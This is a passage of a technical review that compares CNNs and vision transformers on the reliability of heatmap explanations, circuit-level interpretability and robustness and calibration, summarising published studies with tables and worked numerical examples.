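The denominator can come close to zero. If the second derivative is 1 and the sum is −1.9, the denominator is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the weight is 1/0.1 = 10. If a tiny change in the image moves the sum to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes this more likely because every token affects the class score through the same softmax. In a second run on 100 images, the median change on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image reached 523 and twelve maps were uniform. On Swin, which restricts attention to windows, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost equally stable. These results are indirect evidence for their explanation.

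Grad-CAM++ fails less badly on the outline score. It scores 0.44 on ViT-B/16, above SmoothGrad's 0.40, so much of its map still lies on the object even when the highest-valued pixel doesn't.

The times are useful only for large differences, because SmoothGrad came out faster than saliency here even though it computes many gradients and saliency computes only one. LIME's maps were the most concentrated and RISE's the least, but concentration is also hard to interpret, since coarse segments can make a map look concentrated without making it more selective.

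### Do the rankings carry over?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each network and correlated the rankings. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

The average covers kinds of transformer with very different results. Eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 score at least 0.92 on it, so gaps of 0.01 can decide their order. The table's scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 give a correlation of 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++. When six methods are ranked by their outline scores, ResNet-50's ranking has a correlation of 0.82 with ViT-B/16's and −0.09 with EfficientViT-B2's. Six methods are too few for precise estimates, but a CNN ranking seems to be a fair guide to the ranking on a plain ViT and useless for EfficientViT-B2,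 which uses linear attention.

The benchmark provides much less evidence about faithfulness. Its main test blacked out 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, compared the change in the model's score with the heatmap's values for those pixels, and repeated this 20 times. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). For single images, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Twenty pairs of unrelated numbers would give a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the test probably measured mostly noise. A second test, which removed pixels step by step, was inconclusive. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50, 0.01 on ViT-B/16 and −0.09 on MaxViT.

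The benchmark has several other limits. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences. The researchers used one random seed and one preset layer per network for the two CAM methods. Software also affected the results, with Grad-CAM's average instability on ViT-B/16 at 0.27 in the second run instead of 1.94. The researchers took the absolute value of every heatmap, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it and may penalise methods such as integrated gradients and AttnLRP. ResNet-50 was the only CNN, so the benchmark can't show how much methods vary between CNNs.

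### Birds with missing parts

An earlier test suggests that they vary widely. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated images of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, so they could delete a part cleanly and measure the effect on the network's score. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so a deletion didn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image.

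The overall score averages three measures of whether a heatmap highlights all the relevant parts and no irrelevant ones, ranks the parts correctly, and changes appropriately with the class.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input × gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
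| Method of Chefer and colleagues | – | – | 0.86 |

Grad-CAM's score differs far more between the two CNNs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, than between ResNet-50 and the ViT. VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers instead of average pooling, so fitting Grad-CAM's assumption exactly doesn't guarantee the best map. Retraining a network changed the overall score by up to 0.04, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.66 may be due to chance.

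Despite the similar averages, Grad-CAM has a more serious problem on the ViT, where its heatmaps did no better than guessing at distinguishing between classes. To test this, Hesse and colleagues chose two other species that each shared a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The heatmap for each species should give more weight to the pair that species shares with the bird. Grad-CAM passed 78% of these comparisons on ResNet-50 but only 48% on the ViT, where guessing would give about 50%. On the ViT, integrated gradients passed 91%, and the method of Chefer and colleagues passed 95%. The 2026 benchmark couldn't detect this weakness because it tested only heatmaps for the class each network had predicted.

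In a follow-up on real photographs, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided ImageNet images into 16 squares, deleted one square at a time, and correlated the drops in the class score with the heatmap's total in each square. They first fine-tuned every network on images with missing squares. Of the 23 methods they studied, the best for an ordinary ResNet-50 was a version of integrated gradients, with a correlation of only 0.25. BagNet, which classifies from small windows, reached about 0.80 with its built-in heatmap but classified less accurately (68% against 77%).

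Heatmaps were generally most accurate on VGG-16, less accurate on ResNet-50, and least accurate on ViT-B/16. They were also less accurate on deeper ResNets than on shallower ones, so attention may not be the reason for the ViT's lower accuracy. The ranking of heatmap methods was fairly stable across the three networks, which agrees with the outline scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 in the 2026 benchmark.

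On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and its relatives came first when the network had never seen images with missing squares, but integrated gradients came first after it was fine-tuned on such images. An evaluation that deletes pixels can therefore give a method a high score for predicting how the network reacts to images unlike those it was trained on.

### What a hole in the image does to each network

A CNN's filters need a value at every pixel, so removing a region means filling it with something else. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16-pixel patches of images given to ResNet-50. With half of each image covered, the network predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often, apparently because of the pattern of black squares.

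A ViT can instead process only the remaining patches, because attention works with any number of tokens. The researchers dropped the removed patches' tokens before the first attention layer and left the other tokens' position embeddings unchanged. ViT-S then mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. It did worse when they used black patches instead, but still much better than ResNet-50. Both networks were trained with only basic crops and flips, so heavier augmentation for the ViT doesn't explain the difference.

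This bias can make LIME useless on a CNN. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that a LIME heatmap ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. ResNet-50's own heatmaps did no better on it than random ones, while the ViT's own heatmaps changed the most of its predictions, as they should. After they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, its own heatmaps also did best.

Deletion tests are therefore a poor way to compare the two families. If ResNet-50's score falls quickly whatever is missing, even a bad heatmap will seem to mark the important pixels. A ViT's score falls more slowly, so a good heatmap may look weak. Tests that start with a blank image and add regions back probably favour the ViT for the same reason. What replaces the deleted pixels also matters within a single network. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of more than 15 methods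 on ResNet-50 depended heavily on this choice, and that ViTs had the same problem.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* states that dropping tokens avoids the bias, but newer results on medical images suggest it may not do so completely. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that blacking out irrelevant patches of a brain scan could change a ViT-B/16's answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumor was still visible. They measured the bias as the shift in how often the network predicted each class. On one of three medical image sets, excluding the missing patches with attention masks reduced this shift only from 0.170 to 0.150.

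A linear correction to the network's outputs reduced it to 0.009. However, Sridhar and colleagues trained the correction to restore the original prediction even when the covered patches might have contained the real evidence, so it could hide a dependence on those patches that an auditor wants to find.

### What carries over in practice

Integrated gradients is the safest of the older methods to use on a plain ViT, but its values for individual pixels are noisy. It did well in the bird tests, where the researchers added up its values over whole parts of the bird, and poorly in the pointing game, which uses only the highest-scoring pixel. An auditor of a skin-cancer model should keep the signs of the values and compare totals for the lesion, the ruler and the surrounding skin. Repeating this with a second baseline, such as a blurred image, would show whether the black baseline is making dark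 areas look unimportant.

An auditor can use Grad-CAM to quickly find the rough location of the image regions behind a plain ViT's prediction, as long as they report the layer, the feature maps, the source of the gradients and the software. Grad-CAM isn't suitable for explaining why a ViT chose "melanoma" over "mole", because its maps may not distinguish between classes. The method of Chefer and colleagues is better for that. Grad-CAM++ is too unstable for a plain ViT, and neither Grad-CAM nor Grad-CAM++ is reliable on EfficientViT.

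Perturbation methods work on both ViTs and CNNs, but how regions are removed should suit the network. On a ViT, the auditor can drop tokens. On a CNN, the auditor can fill the removed regions in several ways and keep only conclusions that hold for all of them. For either network, if removing random regions of the same size lowers the score as much as removing the highlighted ones, the heatmap hasn't identified what the model relied on.

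## Can the internal computation of each be taken apart into understandable steps?

A heatmap can suggest that a network relied on the ruler in a photo of a mole, but it doesn't show how the network used the ruler. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reconstruct the computation itself, usually as a *circuit*, which is a set of features in different layers, plus the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. CNNs and ViTs give these researchers different starting points.

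### Reading the weights of a CNN

The work on CNNs began with InceptionV1, a network from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that its weights become readable once a researcher knows what the channels on either side respond to. Apart from a constant b<sub>t</sub>, the value of channel t at position p depends only on the previous layer's channels s near that position:

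$$a_t(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_t+\sum_s\sum_{\delta}W_{s\to t}(\delta)\,a_s(p+\delta)\Big).$$

In a 5-by-5 convolution, the offset δ takes 25 values, so a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects one channel to another. The grid is the same for every image and position. *Visualizing Weights* compares feature visualisations to variable names in a program, because they show what each weight connects.

The best-studied example is a family of ten neurons (here, channels) in a fairly early layer. Each responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights that one of these neurons receives from a simpler curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. The neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

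Suppose the arc covers five of the 25 positions, each with a weight of 2, and the other 20 positions each have a weight of −0.5. If the simpler detector outputs 1 along the arc and 0 elsewhere, the total is 5 × 2 = 10. If a repeating texture makes it output 1 at all 25 positions, the total is 5 × 2 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. These weights therefore produce a strong response to a curve but none to a texture made of curves.

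InceptionV1 puts a 1-by-1 convolution before the 5-by-5 one. The researchers multiplied the two to get a single grid, which ignores the ReLU between them.

### Testing the curve neurons

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested what these neurons respond to before explaining how they work. Drawings of curves raised a neuron's activity by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding as the next became active.

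Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's total activity. The researchers attribute much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata missed. They found these curves by drawing the earlier features that had activated the neuron, but many of those features are line and curve detectors, so the drawings would tend to show curves anyway.

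*Zoom In* describes a stricter test, in which researchers set the weights by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations, but they handled colour and texture less well. The test shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves. InceptionV1 may also do other things, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

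Researchers also traced a larger circuit that detects dog heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. A researcher can test such an account by predicting the effect of changing a particular weight.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons, but spent months.

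### Neurons with several meanings

A bigger obstacle is that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues found a case that suggests why this happens. One layer has a neuron for cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this *superposition* and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can usually tell them apart.

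Sparse autoencoders can separate such mixtures. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on five early layers. The ten curve neurons left gaps in the range of orientations, and the autoencoder found curve features that filled several of these gaps. It also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Two of the resulting features each responded to one orientation, and a third still responded to both.

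Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder. Strengthening the penalty on active features lowered its maximum activity and raised that of the two single-curve features. This supports the suspicion, but a stronger penalty could also make the dictionary simpler than the network's own representation. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and relies on chosen examples. The paper adds to the list of curve detectors, but it doesn't extend the circuit because it doesn't trace how later layers use the new features.

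### Why a ViT's output is a sum

A ViT has no fixed grid of weights between patches to read, because attention changes with every image. But thanks to the skip connections, the final CLS token is its starting value plus everything the layers have added to it:

$$z^{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}=z^{0}_{\mathrm{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{Attn}^{l}_{\mathrm{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{MLP}^{l}_{\mathrm{cls}}.$$

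Each attention term is itself a sum over heads h and tokens i:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l}_{\mathrm{cls}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here α is the CLS token's attention to token i, and W<sub>VO</sub> combines the head's value and output matrices. If a linear classifier reads the CLS token, its score for each class splits in the same way. For example, a score of 7 for "waterbird" might consist of 4 from a head that responds to water, 2 from a head that responds to shape and 1 from everything else.

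A final layer normalisation complicates this, because it divides the sum by a number that depends on all the terms. That number is fixed for any one image, so the split is still exact. But removing a term changes the number, which rescales all the other terms.

InceptionV1 has no skip connections, and the original ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, so neither network's output can be split this way. ConvNeXt has no activation function after its additions, so the split by layer also works within each stage. Only the split by head and source token requires attention layers.

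### What the last layers of CLIP add

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this to CLIP's ViTs. They replaced chosen terms in the final sum with their averages over many images, while later layers still received the original values. This measures a layer's *direct effect* on the output, excluding its influence through other layers.

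Replacing all the MLP terms with their averages across images lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the attention terms also made little difference, except in the last four layers. Raghu and colleagues had found that MLPs account for most of the late change in a ViT's CLS token. Both results can hold if much of what the MLPs add is the same for every image, though the results come from different models.

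CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the researchers could describe each head's output in words. They started with 3,498 sentences, mostly written by ChatGPT, and repeated three steps:

1. Compute how well each sentence matches the head's output for each image.
2. Keep the sentence whose match varies most between images.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and from the other sentences.

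Some attention heads specialised. The top sentences for one head were about shapes ("An isosceles triangle"), and those for others were about colours, textures, places or numbers of objects. Many heads had no clear theme.

With 60 sentences per head and all other terms averaged, accuracy was 72.77%. This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems, because each head in ViT-L works with 64 numbers. Its output can vary in only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 suitable directions would cover most of them. These sentences also gave higher accuracy than both common words and random directions at every set size tested, which is better evidence.

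Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the labels are useful on the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify birds on the "wrong" background. The researchers took the heads they had labelled as responding to places or image positions and replaced each head's output with its average. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the worst combination of bird and background. For randomly chosen heads, it gives the best of five attempts.

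| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The labels clearly helped in ViT-L. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, whose worst-group accuracy stayed below 50%.

### How well do people understand single units?

An attention head is a coarse unit, and most circuit work needs smaller ones. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand individual units in nine networks, including CNNs and ViTs. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units.

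Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. None of the newer networks had more understandable units than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the CNN in which researchers had found the curve circuits, so it may have been an unusually favourable place to start. But the task uses only images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, so a polysemantic unit could seem understandable if the example images happened to show each of the things it responds to.

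*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested sparse-autoencoder features as well as neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on the skip path at each layer of three ViTs: a supervised one, CLIP and DINOv2. They rated 640 displays per layer as understandable, possibly understandable or not understandable, without knowing which showed features and which showed neurons. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found features more understandable than neurons in every layer.

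Features in the middle layers got lower ratings than those in early and late layers. Some represented things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, which take effort to recognise. The ratings also measured whether a person saw a pattern, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict a unit's response, so the two studies can't show whether a ViT's features are easier to understand than InceptionV1's neurons.

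The same researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Colours and lines were common in early layers and objects in late ones, as in CNNs. Some early features showed the effect of cutting the image into patches. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a patch. A CNN doesn't have this limitation because its filters overlap as they slide across the image.

### Building a circuit from features

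The *residual replacement model* links these features across layers. To keep the circuits small, it averages each feature over all tokens and skips the details of attention. It estimates the importance of a connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u'),$$

where m is the class score relative to the average class and u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. If u is 3, its median is 1 and the two derivatives are 2 and 0.5, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer before with the strongest connections to them, and so on back to the first layer.

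In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers had features for green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

To test the circuits, the researchers kept only the selected features and set the rest to their medians. Faithfulness is the share of the score that survives. If the full model scores 10, an empty circuit 2 and the selected circuit 9, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. These are the results for 1,500 images, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

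| Contents of the circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by importance | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons chosen by importance | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features chosen at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The evidence is weaker for a circuit's connections than for its features. When the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer, its features in later layers weakened by 54.5% on average in the supervised ViT, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. A circuit can also contain "error" nodes for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so even a faithful circuit may include a part that nobody can interpret.

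The researchers traced a curve feature in the ViT's early layers and found that colour contrasts combine into lines and lines into curves, as in the convolutional network InceptionV1. This suggests that different architectures can build the same feature in a similar way. However, the researchers traced only one feature, and the method doesn't show how attention and the MLPs carry out each step.

The circuits can also reveal unwanted cues. In a picture of a freight car, the "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers looked for such cues in seven classes, using one image per class, and removed the feature responsible. The model then got better at telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect). Its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

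### Finding the connections a class needs

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) includes the attention heads that the residual replacement model leaves out. Its method, Vi-CD, treats each head and each MLP as a node. Because the skip path adds up all earlier outputs, every node has a separate connection to each later layer. Vi-CD limits the number of connections by having all heads in a layer share one input. A ViT-B then has about 2,000 connections.

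Vi-CD runs the model on a photograph and on a copy in which another program has painted over the object. Then, one connection at a time, it replaces the value the connection carries with the value from the painted-over copy. If the class score barely changes, Vi-CD leaves that connection out of the circuit. It finds each circuit using 128 photographs of one class.

In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with roughly 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total, kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. According to the paper, the test covered every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists settings for only 20.

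High accuracy on one class is also a lenient standard, because a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would get every zebra right. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining the circuits for two classes. The combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training.

Two circuits for the same class, found with different photographs, are similar but not identical. Their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, is between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections would share 150. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several partly redundant ways to recognise a class. The circuits may also differ because of small differences between samples and the order in which Vi-CD tests the connections. Either way, a connection's absence from one circuit doesn't prove that the model never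 uses it.

The researchers also found circuits for attacks in which text written on an image misleads CLIP. Weakening the attack's signal along these connections cut the success rate of attacks using large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the intervention targeted text around the border, accuracy on clean images fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. The researchers set the intervention's strength to remove about 90% of successful attacks, so the informative result is the small loss of accuracy. Intervening on random circuits of the same size didn't protect as well.

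The circuit a researcher finds depends on which part of the image they paint over. Vi-CD leaves the background unchanged, so its class circuits largely exclude background cues. To find out how a skin-cancer model uses a ruler in the photo, an auditor would have to paint over the ruler instead of the lesion.

### Circuits for abstract concepts

Identifying the steps of a circuit is harder than showing that the circuit matters. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise concepts such as "angry" in icons. It proposes that the models recognise them through concrete signs, such as fire. The study used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

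Adding fairly strong noise to the paths that contributed most to CLIP's answer, which together carried half of the total contribution, cut the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh. The same noise on random paths had a far smaller effect, which is good evidence that the high-contribution paths matter.

The evidence for the named steps is weaker. A feature could receive a label such as "fire" only if a language model had listed fire as present in that icon. Since icons for "angry" often show fire, the label would tend to look meaningful even if the feature responded to something else, such as the colour red. Human judges found a specific relation to the concept in 74.6% of the links they could classify, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. This confirms that the labels suit the icons, but doesn't show that they describe the features. The transcoders also keep 1,024 features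 active for each token, more than the 768 numbers in the token, so the circuits are simple only after further selection.

### Is either family easier to take apart?

CNNs are easier to understand from their weights than vision transformers are. A description of how one channel feeds another applies to every image, and a researcher can test it by rebuilding the connection by hand. But most of the evidence for this comes from the early layers of one old network. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence that networks share circuits anecdotal.

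ViTs are easier than convolutional networks to divide into contributions and test by intervention, because the skip path keeps each layer's output as a separate term. But the resulting circuits are narrower, because attention can route information differently from one image to the next. The residual replacement model explains one image at a time, and Vi-CD explains one class at a time.

Sparse autoencoders work on both families and reduce the difference between them in what single units mean. None of these studies directly compares the two families using the same tools, so the larger number of recent ViT circuits may reflect which family researchers have been studying. Running the residual replacement model on the ConvNeXt and ViT versions of DINOv3 would be a fairer test, although the method would need extra steps between stages to handle ConvNeXt's shrinking grid.

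Suppose an auditor has found a ruler feature in a skin-cancer model and confirmed that setting it to zero changes the cancer score. In a CNN, the auditor can then read the weights that lead into the feature. In a ViT, the auditor could replace connections one at a time to find which heads carry the ruler's influence to the CLS token.

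## Is either family more trustworthy?

Neither family is more trustworthy in every sense. A classifier can perform well on unusual images but give confidence scores that are too high, or give accurate confidence scores while relying on a cue that doctors would reject. Trustworthiness also depends on whether people can check its explanations. How CNNs and ViTs compare depends on which of these is measured, and training often matters more than architecture.

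### The early case for transformers

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of each image missing, DeiT-S classified 70% correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50, a network of about the same size. DeiT-S also performed better on images with noise, blur and fog, with a corruption error of 54.6, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50, or 65.3 for ResNet-50 trained with heavier augmentation.

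The occlusion result exaggerates the difference between the designs. DeiT's usual training recipe includes erasing and pasting augmentations, so DeiT-S was trained on images with missing regions. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that such augmentations made both a ViT-S and a ResNet-50 much more tolerant of missing patches. Jain and colleagues also showed that black squares are themselves a misleading cue for a ResNet-50.

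In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared ViTs and ResNets trained on three amounts of data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the ViTs handled corrupted images worse than ResNets of similar size. With 12.8 million training images, most ViTs became more robust, and with JFT-300M they beat the ResNets on most corruptions.

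They also tested *adversarial attacks*, which make changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but are chosen to mislead the network as much as possible. Both families were vulnerable, but an attack computed for one rarely worked on the other. Changes designed to fool a ViT-B/16 lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy by only 2.5 points, and changes designed for the ResNet lowered the ViT's by 0.4. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that combining different models can therefore protect against attackers who can't see inside them. An attacker who has both networks could still look for a change that fools both.

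### What equal training changed

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies compared networks of different sizes, trained in different ways. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 passes through ImageNet and got nearly equal accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). They then looked for changes to the ResNet's training or design that would close each gap in robustness.

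| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, best version | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under tiny changes, after training on attacks | 32.3% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Accuracy with adversarial patches pasted in | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Error on ImageNet-C (corrupted images; lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy on stylised images | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

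The best version of the ResNet differs between rows. For tiny changes, it needed only GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, in place of ReLU. For adversarial patches, it needed two augmentations. The more effective one, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Without training on attacks, both networks scored 0% when each pixel could change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, so neither design protects against a capable attacker.

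DeiT-S kept its lead on the other three tests. It also stayed ahead of a ResNet-50 distilled from it, which reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. Bai and colleagues credit the self-attention design. But ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts ResNets at a disadvantage. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also disputes the self-attention explanation and traces part of the benefit to other features of transformers.

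### Newer convolutional networks

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a CNN, and found no clear winner. The two families had similar weaknesses, including reliance on texture and backgrounds.

Occlusion might be an exception. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, replaced patches of test images with patches from other photographs, and ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin. They call this difference incontrovertible, but their other tests gave mixed results (accuracy in per cent):

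| What hides the object | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out objects pasted onto photographs | 47.6 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| Objects in simulated scenes | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Real blocks and cardboard in front of real objects | 40.4 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |

After training on images with replaced patches, ConvNeXt matched Swin on the patch test. But on pasted objects, ConvNeXt-T improved only from 47.6% to 48.9%. Training with square patches apparently improves robustness to square patches more than to objects. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) also used real occlusions and found that transformers did better and that CutMix helped little.

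ConvNeXt does better when objects appear at unusual sizes or angles. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) found it more robust than Swin to changes in object scale and to rare views from the top and front. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2024), Vishniakov, Shen and Liu compared a ConvNeXt and a ViT that both reach 85.5% on ImageNet. When they enlarged the images threefold and kept the centre, ConvNeXt scored 68.5% and the ViT 54.8%.

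Transformers have a moderate lead in the broadest recent comparison. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 models, including a set of 46 in which they matched newer CNNs and transformers by size. Both groups averaged 81% on ImageNet. On corrupted images, the CNNs kept 62% of their accuracy and the transformers 69%. On sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles, the figures were 54% and 62%. The transformers' lead against adversarial attacks wasn't statistically significant. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they had less control over this comparison than over their others.

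Training had a larger effect on unfamiliar styles. Starting from self-supervised weights, then fine-tuning the whole network, raised the share of accuracy kept from 58% to 73%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) likewise found that some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, outperformed models trained on far more images.

Two works from 2026 report similarly mixed results. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* finds transformers generally more robust but notes that EfficientNet, a CNN, can match them. *In Transformer We Trust?* rates ViTs as strong on natural variation but weaker than ResNets against changes to an image's *phase*. If an image is written as a sum of waves, the phase sets where each wave's peaks fall.

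### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

A network can also fail on ordinary photographs if it learned a shortcut. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned both families on the Waterbirds dataset. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, for two networks of 22 and 23.5 million parameters:

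| First trained on | Small ViT | ResNet-50 type |
|---|---|---|
| The larger ImageNet (12.8 million images) | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| Standard ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 46.7% | 63.5% |

Which family does better depends on pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the amount of data, but the two ViTs were also trained with different augmentations, which may explain part of it.

They then placed each bird on both backgrounds and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same. With more training data, the ViT was more consistent, at 93.3% to the ResNet's 88.9%. With less data, the order again reversed, and the ResNet led by 78.7% to 74.3%. In Hesse and colleagues' matched set, transformers and CNNs relied on the object instead of the background to nearly the same degree, scoring 0.93 and 0.92.

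### Is the confidence accurate?

A model is well *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|,$$

where bin B<sub>j</sub> holds |B<sub>j</sub>| of the n predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the score doesn't show the direction.

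Vishniakov and colleagues found ConvNeXt better calibrated than the ViT after training on labels. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the reverse:

| Study and models | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Vishniakov and colleagues, trained on labels | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Vishniakov and colleagues, trained on captions | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| The same, large models with more captions | 0.017 | 0.030 |
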